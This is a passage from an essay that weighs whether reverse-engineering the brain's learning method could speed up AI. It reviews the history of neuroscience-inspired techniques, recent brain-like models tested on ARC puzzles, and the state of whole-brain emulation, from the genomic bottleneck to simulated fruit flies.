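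Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck". The genome can't store a finished brain, so it stores compact rules for wiring one. He thinks evolution has selected rules that produce useful circuits before any learning. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. In his view, most animal behaviour comes from such innate circuits rather than from clever learning algorithms.

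Byrnes can assign a spider's hunting to its steering system, but Zador and his colleagues later showed that innate ability can also be encoded compactly for a network that normally has to learn. In *Encoding Innate Ability through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), they compressed the connection strengths of artificial networks by several orders of magnitude and then rebuilt the networks from the compressed version. In some cases the rebuilt network performed almost as well as the fully trained one, without any further training. So the small size of the genome does not prove that the cortex starts out without knowledge, and Byrnes needs evidence like the monkey experiment to show that it does.

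The brain's learning method could fit in the genome and still be complex enough to take researchers a very long time to recover. The genome holds about 750 megabytes of data. If only 1% of it described how the brain learns, that would equal almost 190,000 lines of code at 40 characters a line, or about 300 times the length of nanoGPT.

### Chimpanzees, frogs and whales

The comparison with chimpanzees is meant to show that the human advantage cannot depend on many new parts. Byrnes adds that people with the same brain design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah. This is a good argument against the idea that the brain is a set of special-purpose tools. But it only shows that turning an ape's brain into a human one took few changes, and engineers don't have an ape's brain to start from, which evolution took hundreds of millions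 of years to produce.

Byrnes answers that the basic learning method is much older than apes. He thinks the earliest vertebrates had a simple version half a billion years ago, and that a structure in fruit flies called the mushroom body may have the same origin. Later animals had more of this learning system. The telencephalon, which includes the cortex, makes up 22% of a frog's brain, 45% of a crocodile's, 51% of a chicken's, 79% of a chimpanzee's and 87% of a human's. If he is right, evolution has since mostly enlarged the learning system and added instincts, most of which engineers could skip.

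In *Beyond scaling*, Werbos and Wack (2026) divide mammals' brains into four levels (rodent, primate, human and cetacean, the group that includes whales and dolphins) and argue that no lineage reached a new level through enlargement alone. In their account, rodents learn only from their own experience. Primates also learn by watching, with the help of mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal acts and when it sees another animal do the same. They say that most current AI replicates the rodent level. If their theory is right, an engineer who recovered only what all mammals' brains have in common would still lack the parts that made primates and people different.

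Their evidence for a separate human level comes mainly from ion channels, the pores through which electric current enters and leaves a neuron. In nine of ten mammal species, the density of these channels changes with neuron size according to the same rule. Human neurons have far fewer channels than the rule predicts. That saves energy, which the brain may spend on long-distance connections. This saving could matter a great deal to an animal without mattering to a computer program, and it doesn't show that people use a new learning rule. The cetacean level is even more speculative because nobody has recorded brain activity in whales or dolphins during complex behaviour.

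Studies of primate brain wiring suggest continuity between species. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* compares 14 primate species whose brains differ up to 350-fold in size, and reports that long-range connections become sparser as brains grow, following scaling relationships that the species share. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (2023) also attributes new mental abilities to changes in brain architecture, but it dates one important change, the use of feedback loops, as far back as insects. Changes that old are compatible with the small evolutionary distance between chimpanzees and people, but an engineer would still have to reproduce them.

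### Studying a microprocessor as if it were a brain

Even if the method is simple, researchers have to recognise it in their data. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tried neuroscience's usual techniques on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understand completely. It has 3,510 transistors and powered early home computers and games consoles. Enthusiasts had photographed its circuits and built a working simulation from them, so the researchers had a perfect wiring diagram and could record every transistor while the simulated chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

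They began by disabling one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to particular parts of a brain. A little under half of the transistors were essential to all three games, and about as many made no difference to any. Disabling some of the others stopped only one game. These transistors carried out elementary operations that the game happened to need, but a careless researcher might have mistaken one for a "Donkey Kong transistor" dedicated to that game.

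Other methods also gave familiar-looking results. Some transistors were active mainly when a point on the screen had a certain brightness, although they had no direct role in controlling brightness. Averaging the activity over parts of the chip produced rhythms like those in brain recordings. A statistical analysis of all the transistors together picked out the chip's clock signal. None of the methods revealed that the chip fetches instructions from memory, carries them out one by one, and has separate units for arithmetic and for storing intermediate results.

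The games were in the software, and the same chip could have run other programs. Similarly, much of the activity in an adult brain reflects what that person has learned. This fits Byrnes's distinction between a learning method and its results, but it also suggests that the method will be hard to see in an adult brain.

Collecting more data may not be enough to understand how a brain works. Jonas and Kording already had all of the chip's wiring and activity, so more recordings of the same three games would have added little. A wider range of programs might have helped to separate the chip's own operations from those of a particular game. In real brains, detailed maps have sometimes failed to settle even small questions. Researchers had argued for half a century over two models of how simple visual circuits detect motion. A 2017 map of such a circuit in the fruit fly showed which connections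 excite and which inhibit, but researchers still could not tell from it which model was right. Much larger maps of whole brains are now in progress.

Better theory seems more promising. An engineer who knows what an adding circuit is can look for one in a chip and recognise it. Galois calls for theories at a level between single neurons and whole brain regions, and thinks the lack of them may limit progress towards human-like AI. Byrnes expects the most from researchers who combine neuroscience and psychology with knowledge of useful algorithms. Jonas and Kording also blamed the methods rather than the complexity of the chip, and proposed testing new methods on such chips.

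Werbos and Wack used a theory of learning to search for a pattern in the brain that nobody would have looked for otherwise. When engineers train an artificial network, signals first run forwards to produce an answer, and then corrections run backwards to adjust the connections. Werbos, who worked out this procedure in 1974, predicted that the cortex would also alternate between a forward and a backward pass. He and Wack tested this on existing recordings of neurons. In each cycle of about 153 milliseconds, the order of firing in the second half looked more like a mirror image of the first half than a repetition of it, and the mirror-image model had about a third less error than the repetition model. But this evidence comes from one dataset, which the theory's own author analysed, and a reversed firing order doesn't prove that the neurons were passing back corrections.

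### Why has nobody found it already?

Byrnes argues that the cortex proves that an undiscovered learning method exists. There are dozens of contradictory theories about what its layers do. A correct and complete theory would let someone build a simulation that could see, talk and do science, but the existing simulations are toys. This is his main reply to the objection, which he associates with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, that somebody would surely have found a far more powerful kind of AI by now if one were possible. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs that people could have made years earlier are rare in profitable fields, and he can list only a few, such as wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025.

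The cortex proves that some learning method exists, but not that the method is simple enough for people to find or efficient enough to beat the alternatives. Suitcase wheels are a poor comparison because hardly anybody was looking for them, while by Byrnes's own account researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex. Every year without success should make a simple answer seem somewhat less likely, though perhaps not by much if most of the money went into cataloguing cells and not into theories of learning.

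In 2025, Byrnes made a better comparison, with the Riemann hypothesis. A formula gives the approximate number of primes below any limit, and the hypothesis tightly restricts how far the true count can differ from that estimate. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and a $1 million prize for a proof had gone unclaimed for 25 years. Byrnes said the problem might have remained unsolved even if companies had spent billions on it. He also said its difficulty did not mean the proof had to be intricate, since many proofs look elegant once found.

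On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed that several checking programs had accepted the proof (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

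Part of the analogy has held up well. A proof existed all along, but mathematicians missed it for 167 years despite the prize and the prestige. The failure to find something so far is therefore weak evidence that it does not exist. But those who expect investment to bring progress can also cite the proof, which came from a company that spends enormous sums on AI, a year after Byrnes wrote.

His suggestion about elegance has held up less well. Alpöge tried to write a version that people could read, but Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that it passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians may still find a much shorter proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he guided the search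 from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So the central idea could be fairly short even though the details are not. But for now the example shows that a problem stated in one sentence can have an enormous solution. At 40 characters a line, 17 million lines take up about 680 megabytes, nearly as much as the human genome. A learning method could be that unwieldy and still be consistent with Byrnes's argument from the genome's size.

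A proposed learning algorithm is also harder to check than a mathematical proof. The proof checker Lean can verify a proof automatically, so an AI can try many approaches and discard the failures. No program can confirm that a learning algorithm would develop into a human-level mind. Researchers have to train it, perhaps for months, and a promising design may fail only because a setting is wrong or a drive is missing. Unlike mathematicians, though, they can measure a working example in the brain.

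The proof also casts doubt on another of Byrnes's predictions. He expected language models to help in the search for a brain-like method only in the way that existing research tools do, such as search engines and programming libraries. Claude did much more than that for the proof. Byrnes also says it makes little difference to him whether people or language models discover the method, because the dangers that follow are the same. But it could affect how much anyone understands. His older essay used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a simple pattern that nobody could explain, and Romero notes that mathematicians now know it is true without knowing why. An AI system might likewise produce a learning algorithm as good as the brain's and leave its users unable to explain how either one works.

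## Has borrowing from the brain sped up AI so far?

Engineers have been using ideas about the brain since the 1940s, long before anyone had a good theory of how it learns, so this approach already has a track record. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who co-founded DeepMind, and three colleagues gave a favourable account of it in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), arguing that neuroscience helps in two ways. It suggests new algorithms, and it can give engineers more confidence in an existing algorithm when the brain turns out to do something similar. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Zador, Richards and colleagues, also called neuroscience an important driver of AI progress and urged more investment in research that joins the two fields.

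Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, examined such claims and concluded instead that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, but that ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

The history of particular ideas helps to answer this question. Borrowing an idea sped up AI only if engineers got it from the study of brains or minds before they had a working version of their own, and would have taken longer to find it without that help. The second condition is much harder to establish.

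### Artificial neurons and convolution

The artificial neuron is the clearest case. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described each brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off, and showed that a network of such devices could do simple calculations. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), they were trying to explain the nervous system and laid the foundation for AI by accident. Their work also reached the designers of ordinary computers. John von Neumann's 1945 report on the EDVAC, an early computer, had a chapter on whether the machine was enough like a brain, and the report cited only McCulloch and Pitts, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site.

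McCulloch and Pitts had no method for training their network. Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron added one, which adjusted the strength of its connections after each mistake. This method worked for only a single layer of adjustable connections. Training networks with several layers required backpropagation, which Werbos worked out in 1974 and which runs corrections backwards through the network. Backpropagation comes from calculus, and many neuroscientists have doubted that real neurons could carry it out.

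Psychologists still contributed to the success of neural networks. David Rumelhart and James McClelland began working together in the 1970s on how people recognise letters, and Rumelhart later helped popularise backpropagation in a 1986 paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. In Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine*, McClelland says he "was never thinking about building an AI". The idea of a neural network came decades before its commercial success, mostly because engineers lacked enough data and fast enough chips. More neuroscience would probably not have shortened the delay much.

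Convolutional networks, which dominated machine vision for most of the 2010s, were also inspired by biology. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to an edge at one angle in one place, and others responded to the same edge anywhere in a slightly larger area. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in 1980 in the neocognitron, a network that alternated layers of the two kinds of cell. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network with backpropagation to read handwritten postcodes. The field embraced the approach in 2012, when a larger version called AlexNet easily beat its rivals at labelling photographs.

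Engineers also made convolutional networks apply the same small set of connection strengths at every position in the image, so that whatever a network learns about an edge in one corner applies everywhere. Brains can't do this, because a neuron has no way to copy its connection strengths to a neuron elsewhere. Signal-processing engineers already slid filters across images in this way, so they might have arrived at such a network without the experiments on cats. But Fukushima did start from Hubel and Wiesel's findings, and his network came 32 years before AlexNet. It is probably the best example of engineers taking a useful design from neuroscience.

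### Learning from rewards

Temporal-difference learning came from psychology. It lets a program learn from its own changing predictions, without waiting to find out how things end. A backgammon program, for example, estimates its chance of winning, makes a move, sees the reply and estimates again. The second estimate is better informed, so the program corrects the first one towards it. The size of the correction depends on the error

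δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the reward the program expected from the old position, V(s′) is what it expects from the new one, r is any reward it received in between, and γ is a number no greater than one that discounts later rewards.

Rich Sutton, who has a psychology degree, developed the method with Andrew Barto from theories of animal conditioning. The leading theory, from 1972, held that animals learn when a reward surprises them, and Sutton and Barto extended it to predictions that change from moment to moment. The method also had a precedent in engineering. Arthur Samuel's 1959 draughts program adjusted its score for a position to match the score of the position reached a few moves later. In the early 1990s, the method had its first striking success with TD-Gammon, which learned to play backgammon nearly as well as the best human players.

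Neuroscience came in afterwards. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like δ. They fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when an expected reward fails to arrive. This is a very good example of the reassurance Hassabis described, but by then the algorithm was already beating people at backgammon. *Crossing the Cleft* (Chance, Aimone and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar distinction, describing the perceptron as a simple model of a biological neuron and reinforcement learning as closer to psychology, because it deals with what a mind does at a fairly abstract level.

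### Replay and attention

DeepMind made experience replay famous with a program that learned to play 49 Atari video games. The program stored its past moves and their results, and trained on random samples of them. Training on a game's frames in order can make a network unstable, because successive frames are nearly identical. DeepMind's researchers called the technique biologically inspired because the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, replays recent experiences during sleep and rest.

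But Long-Ji Lin had introduced experience replay for reinforcement learning by 1992, to get more use out of each experience. The best-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats appeared in 1994, and the theory that Hassabis and colleagues cite, in which the hippocampus gradually teaches the cortex, dates from 1995. Neuroscience may have encouraged DeepMind to revive the method, but it can't have been the method's source.

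Attention matters most to present-day AI but owes the least to the brain. When a language model processes a word, attention weights every earlier word by how relevant it seems and mixes information from those words in proportion. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced the modern form in 2014 for machine translation. Existing networks compressed a whole sentence into one list of numbers before translating it, and did badly on long sentences. Bahdanau has said that he thought of how his eyes moved back and forth between two texts during translation exercises at school, and that Bengio suggested the word "attention" late in the writing. The idea therefore drew partly on introspection, but not on measurements of brains.

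Human attention is also a way of coping with limited capacity. People pick out one voice at a party because they can't follow them all. A standard transformer has no such limit and compares every word with every earlier word in its input, which is why long inputs take so much computation. The Transmitter describes transformers as un-brain-like, with no internal dynamics and no ability to tell time. Even Anthony Zador, one of the strongest advocates of borrowing from the brain, told Middlebrooks (2024), in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, that transformers are "almost a counter-example" to the successes of that approach.

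### The bitter lesson

Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) uses the history of AI to argue against copying the mind too closely. Researchers who build their own understanding of a problem into a program get quick improvements and find the work satisfying, but the program then reaches a plateau. A simpler method keeps improving as computation gets cheaper, and eventually outperforms it. Sutton's examples include chess, where Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, and speech recognition, where statistical methods overtook programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. He names search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem able to use unlimited computation.

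Sutton's essay leaves more room for brain-like AGI than its reputation suggests. He objects to building in the contents of minds, such as what people know about space or objects, because those contents are endlessly complex. He wants engineers to build in only the methods that can discover such things. Steven Byrnes proposes to reverse-engineer the cortex's learning method and leave out what adults know, which is compatible with Sutton's view if the method is general and keeps improving with more computation.

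If Sutton is right, the borrowings that survive should be the ones that scale. Artificial neurons fit his argument well, since a network of them contains almost no knowledge until it trains. Convolution is a harder test, because it builds in the assumption that objects look the same wherever they appear. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested the value of that assumption in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) by cutting images into patches and feeding them to a transformer, which had to learn most of what it needed to know about the layout of images from the data. Good convolutional networks did better when both were trained on about 1.3 million images, but the transformer did better with 300 million. Later work showed that well-designed convolutional networks can keep up with transformers at that scale too, which suggests that the assumption was mainly a substitute for data and not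 a serious handicap.

Other cases fit Sutton's argument badly. Brains are full of loops, and the LSTM networks that handled language before transformers were also recurrent, meaning that they read one word at a time and carried a memory forward. Recurrence is a general method with little built-in knowledge, so his argument gives no reason to expect it to lose to transformers. It lost largely because a graphics chip does thousands of calculations at once, while an LSTM has to finish one word before it starts the next. Spiking networks, which imitate the pulses of real neurons, also run poorly on ordinary chips. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that an idea can win because it suits the machines that happen to exist.

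Temporal-difference learning also scales well, yet some of the most important recent training doesn't use it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its R1 reasoning model by having it write several answers to each question and reinforcing those that scored above the group's average. No part of the system had to predict future reward. So an idea borrowed from the brain can be general and scale well, yet still lose to a simpler method. The test is also partly circular, because researchers judge whether an idea scales mostly by looking at the systems that companies have chosen to scale up. The bitter lesson is a good warning against programming in human knowledge, but a much weaker guide to which learning method will win.

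### What researchers cite

Histories that draw only on famous examples can mislead. In *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, 2026), Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, used citations to study the wider pattern. He found that the connection between the fields is real and gaining momentum, but narrow. Neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI, such as software for analysing data, while much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte concludes that AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little" in their machinery and operating principles.

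We would expect a flow of classical concepts if engineers took the main ideas decades ago and have seldom gone back for more. That is a reason to doubt that current neuroscience will speed up AI, though it is little evidence about discoveries nobody has made yet. Citations are also an imperfect record, since an engineer may cite a famous paper on the visual cortex out of politeness, or use an idea without citing it because it is so familiar.

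Two commentaries listed on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page give neuroscience more credit. The neuroscientist Kimberly Stachenfeld argues that the rising absolute number of AI papers inspired by neuroscience shows substantial influence, and that many design choices in current AI tools parallel properties that researchers attribute to the brain. Her first point is a fair correction to measures based on shares, because AI research has grown so fast that a healthy line of work could shrink as a fraction of it. Her second point is weaker evidence of borrowing. Experience replay closely parallels a process in the hippocampus, for example, but Lin developed it before neuroscientists had identified that process.

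The other commentary proposes tracing the people who carried ideas between the fields, since citation graphs may underestimate the influence. There are enough such people to trace. Hinton studied experimental psychology, Hassabis has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, and Sutton took his first degree in psychology. Their training may have helped them persist with neural networks and reinforcement learning when both were unfashionable. That persistence could well have sped up AI by years without showing up in citations.

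David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist, has watched the relationship between neuroscience and AI change over almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. He was also one of 27 co-authors on the 2022 appeal by Zador and colleagues. His interview in The Transmitter, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), discusses how the fields have diverged and where they might still meet. The article's summary is that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and that neuroscience may still have something to offer AI in the long term. That order matters for a race to superintelligence, because if neuroscience helps only after AI has transformed it, scaling will already have produced most of the progress.

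### Programs modelled on human thought

Researchers have tried the psychological route for as long as any other. Soar dates from the early 1980s. The psychologist John Anderson introduced ACT-R in 1993, building on a 1983 version called ACT*. Soar and ACT-R are both still in use, and each works mainly through rules of the form "if the situation is like this, do that".

Soar's most impressive performance came in 1997, during a military training exercise called Synthetic Theater of War. A version named TacAir-Soar flew all the simulated US fixed-wing aircraft for 48 hours without a break. It followed orders, changed plans in flight, and communicated with people and other simulated pilots. ACT-R had its greatest practical success in schools. Its makers wrote models of how pupils solve algebra problems, including their common mistakes, and a tutoring program used them to work out where a pupil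 had gone wrong. *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2014), by John Pane and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, tested the algebra course in 147 schools. The course made no clear difference in its first year, but in the second it raised an average high-school pupil's score by about eight percentile points.

Both programs did these jobs well because people had written down the necessary knowledge. TacAir-Soar needed thousands of rules, none of which would have helped it teach algebra. Soar can learn in a limited way. When its rules don't determine what to do next, it searches for an answer and stores the result as a new rule, so it doesn't have to search again. But in 1990 Milind Tambe, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom showed that some learned rules took so long to check that the program became slower as it learned. Neither program could learn from raw data to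 see or to use everyday language, the tasks at which neural networks later did best.

ACT-R was meant mainly to explain human behaviour, and it predicts people's response times and errors on many tasks, so it would be unfair to call it a failure. But four decades of work produced capable specialists rather than general intelligence, which is the pattern Sutton describes. These programs may have organised memory and control correctly, or at least well enough, but they lacked a powerful way to acquire knowledge. Fan and Lan's finding that many of the old mechanisms have reappeared in language-model agents is consistent with this, because a language model supplies the knowledge the old programs lacked.

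### Was it the brain-like part that worked?

In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which seemed to show that a brain-like design could greatly reduce the training an AI needs. With only 27 million adjustable numbers and about a thousand training examples per task, it scored about 40% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. That beat some much larger language models. Its designers credited a hierarchy of fast and slow processes borrowed from the brain. One module does slow, abstract planning, while the other does quick, detailed calculations and sends back the results.

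ARC Prize, which runs the puzzles, tested which parts of the design mattered. The model scored 32% on hidden puzzles, still remarkable for its size. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size changed the score by no more than about five percentage points. An outer loop, to which the original paper had given little attention, mattered much more. It feeds the model's answer back in to be improved, and a single round of this added 13 points. The model had also trained on the worked examples from the evaluation puzzles. When ARC Prize trained it on those alone, it still reached 31%, compared with 41% for the full training. It had mostly learned to solve particular puzzles, and had learned much less about puzzles in general.

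Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung went further in *Less Is More* (2025). She dropped the biological reasoning and the second module, and kept the repeated refinement. Her model was about a quarter of the size and scored higher, at 45%. The original designers may have needed inspiration from the brain to reach a design that others could simplify. But the part they took from neuroscience contributed little to the result, and only a test that removes one part at a time could have shown this.

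The Thousand Brains Project has a closer tie to neuroscience. It grew out of Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta and is based on the theory that each small column of the cortex learns complete models of objects. Its software, Monty, moves a simulated sensor over an object and records what it senses at each location. Several learning modules can then vote on what the object is. Niels Leadholm, Viviane Clay and colleagues report in *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) that Monty learned to recognise 77 household objects from a small number of views. It could add new objects without forgetting old ones, whereas neural networks often forget, and training it took several orders of magnitude less computation than training a vision transformer.

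Brain-like designs are supposed to bring this kind of saving, but the comparison covers only the recognition of 77 objects. Monty has depth measurements and its sensor's location, so it starts with information about three-dimensional shape that a network has to extract from flat images. A vision transformer's training also gives it abilities that this task doesn't use. The result is good evidence that storing features by location is an efficient way to learn shapes. It is unknown whether the saving would carry over to language or mathematics, and Sutton's history includes many methods that outperformed others on small problems but fell behind on large ones.

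AlexNot (2026) is a purely symbolic program, with no neural network. Case and Danger wanted to find out how far such a program could go, and they took the three principles in their paper's title, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, from cognitive science. Given a puzzle, AlexNot looks for a short program that turns each "before" picture into its "after" picture. It evolves a population of candidate programs by changing and recombining them, favouring those that describe the examples most compactly. It uses pattern-matchers for simple ideas such as counting, movement and sameness to guide what it tries next.

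AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the first set. Each puzzle took about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and cost $0.000035. Case and Danger consider the score comparable to those of the top three entries in the 2025 contest, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. The comparison is approximate because those entries ran on private puzzles. AlexNot combined with the previous year's winning neural network scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard.

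The cost is extraordinarily low, which shows that some abstract reasoning needs very little computation. But the puzzles' makers deliberately limited them to concepts that nearly all people share, such as counting and movement, and AlexNot's pattern-matchers have concepts of that kind built in. Its knowledge of these concepts came from developmental psychologists and from Case and Danger, so the $0.000035 doesn't include the cost of acquiring it. Two of AlexNot's three principles, compression and search, also have long histories in computer science. Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI, and present the program as a proof of concept for combining symbols with neural networks.

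### Where the measured gains came from

Researchers have tried to measure how much of AI's progress came from larger computers and how much from better methods, which gives some idea of how much borrowing from the brain could have contributed. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues compared models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months. Even so, they attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to additional compute, which leaves at most 40% for all algorithmic ideas, including any that came from the brain.

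In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues investigated which ideas had made training more efficient. An earlier estimate implied that better algorithms had produced a 22,000-fold gain over the same years. Gundlach's team removed important innovations from small models one at a time, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the published literature added less than another factor of ten. The team then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. By extrapolating to the largest models, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from replacing LSTMs with transformers.

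Most of that figure rests on extrapolation, and progress was far slower for small models. Byrnes notes in *The Nature of LLM Algorithmic Progress* (2026) that published estimates agree on improvements of roughly three or four times a year but measure different things, such as the cost of training a model and the cost of running a finished one. A brain-like design might improve one of these and not the other, so a single yearly rate is a poor way to judge it.

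Gundlach's result gives Byrnes some support, because it shows that a new design can follow a better scaling curve, as he expects the brain's method to do. But it also counts against borrowing from the brain. The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, whose memory Hassabis and colleagues had compared to human working memory, with the transformer, which Zador can't reconcile with the brain. The eight researchers who designed the transformer, most of them at Google, wanted a translation system that would train faster on the chips they had. The studies of these gains start in 2012 and compare one neural network with another, so they leave out the benefit of neural networks themselves, which are by far the most valuable thing AI has taken from neuroscience.

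## Could a brain be copied without being understood?

Engineers who borrow from the brain have to work out which of its features matter, but whole brain emulation would avoid this by copying everything. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), written after a workshop in Oxford, sets out a plan for doing so. They thought this would require a database of the brain's parts and connections, and knowledge of the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. They accepted that the builders would also need some broader understanding to know which data to collect and how to test the result.

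### From preserved tissue to a running model

Technicians would first preserve the brain with chemicals and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). An electron microscope photographs each slice. Software traces every neuron from one image to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. Modellers then estimate whether each connection excites or inhibits the next neuron, how strongly, and after what delay. Finally, they run the model, preferably in a simulated body, and compare it with the living animal.

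Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, use the example of a diary to explain why this comparison has to cover more than behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event that is not in the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing, because it would reproduce the brain's internal processes as well as their results.

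Checking those processes requires recordings from living brains, which lag behind the maps. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The best recordings covered about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half the neurons of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm. Most of these recordings took between one and thirty readings a second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes. In mice, researchers can follow about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain.

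### How much detail is enough?

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which a computer might model a brain. At the coarsest, a program has one module for each mental function. At the finest, it tracks quantum interactions between molecules. Most of the workshop's participants expected emulation to need something between levels 4 and 6:

| Level | What the model includes | Speed | Memory |
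|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Neurons that fire, and the state of each connection | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 8,000 terabytes |
| 5 | Also the voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10²² FLOP/s | 10,000 terabytes |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals | 10²⁵ FLOP/s | 1 million terabytes |

The level 5 estimate divides the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ small compartments, each updated 10,000 times a second at 1,000 operations per update.

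Brain emulation assumes that the brain has some level below which the details stop mattering. Physicists can predict a laser's behaviour without following each atom, but they can't predict a turbulent fluid while ignoring its small eddies. If the brain is like turbulence at every level of detail, emulation is infeasible. Sandberg and Bostrom treat the existence of such a level as a question for experiments, and nobody has answered it yet.

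More recent estimates of the computing power needed are near the low end of the table. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary by Zanichelli and colleagues, estimates that a human-scale model would need about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and one to three petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). That is 10,000 times the speed that Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match a brain's abilities. Running one emulated person for a year would take about 3×10²⁶ FLOP, more than half of what xAI used to train Grok 4. Emulating a mind would therefore take a lot of computing power, however much research and training it saved.

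The hardware to emulate a human brain already exists. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, calculates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, mainly to hold the state of all the synapses. The memo's author made many of its estimates with the help of an AI model. Amazon's New Carlisle site has the equivalent of 700,000 H100s. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected the main obstacles to be computing power and money for scanning. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* instead identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the main obstacle.

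### Flies that walk, groom and eat

The largest complete map so far covers the central nervous system of a male fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026) report in *A connectomics milestone* that it contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections and includes the nerve cord, through which the brain controls the body. An earlier map of a female fly's brain had about 140,000 neurons.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the female map into a working model in 2024. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that they used crude assumptions. Every simulated neuron has the same settings and fires when its summed inputs reach a threshold. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by one constant, which the researchers tuned by trial and error. Even so, when they activated the neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons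 respond to taste and are needed to start feeding. Futurism reports that it predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in which Shiu holds shares, gave this model a body. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a simulated fly that follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. Much of this behaviour came from outside the brain model, although many people took the fly for the first uploaded animal. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, but the brain model steers the controllers through only a handful. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each of these few neurons affects the fly's speed or turning. The visual system was running, but its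 activity had little effect on what the fly did.

The model also has no hunger and can't learn. Eon Systems says the result does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour. The company gives no accuracy figure for the embodied version, and the 95% figure is for the earlier model, which had no body.

After the male map came out in September, hobbyists connected it to video games such as Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault looked at the code where he could find it and concluded that most of these demonstrations don't close the loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been overtrained on one song and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, a flexible controller trained on top of the connectome produced the behavior. The 2024 model is still the best evidence for emulation, because its builders adjusted very little and still recovered part of what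 the fly's circuits do. But feeding and grooming are largely innate, and Mineault notes that wiring determines function more in flies than in the mammalian cortex, where learning plays a much larger part.

### From a fly to a mouse and a person

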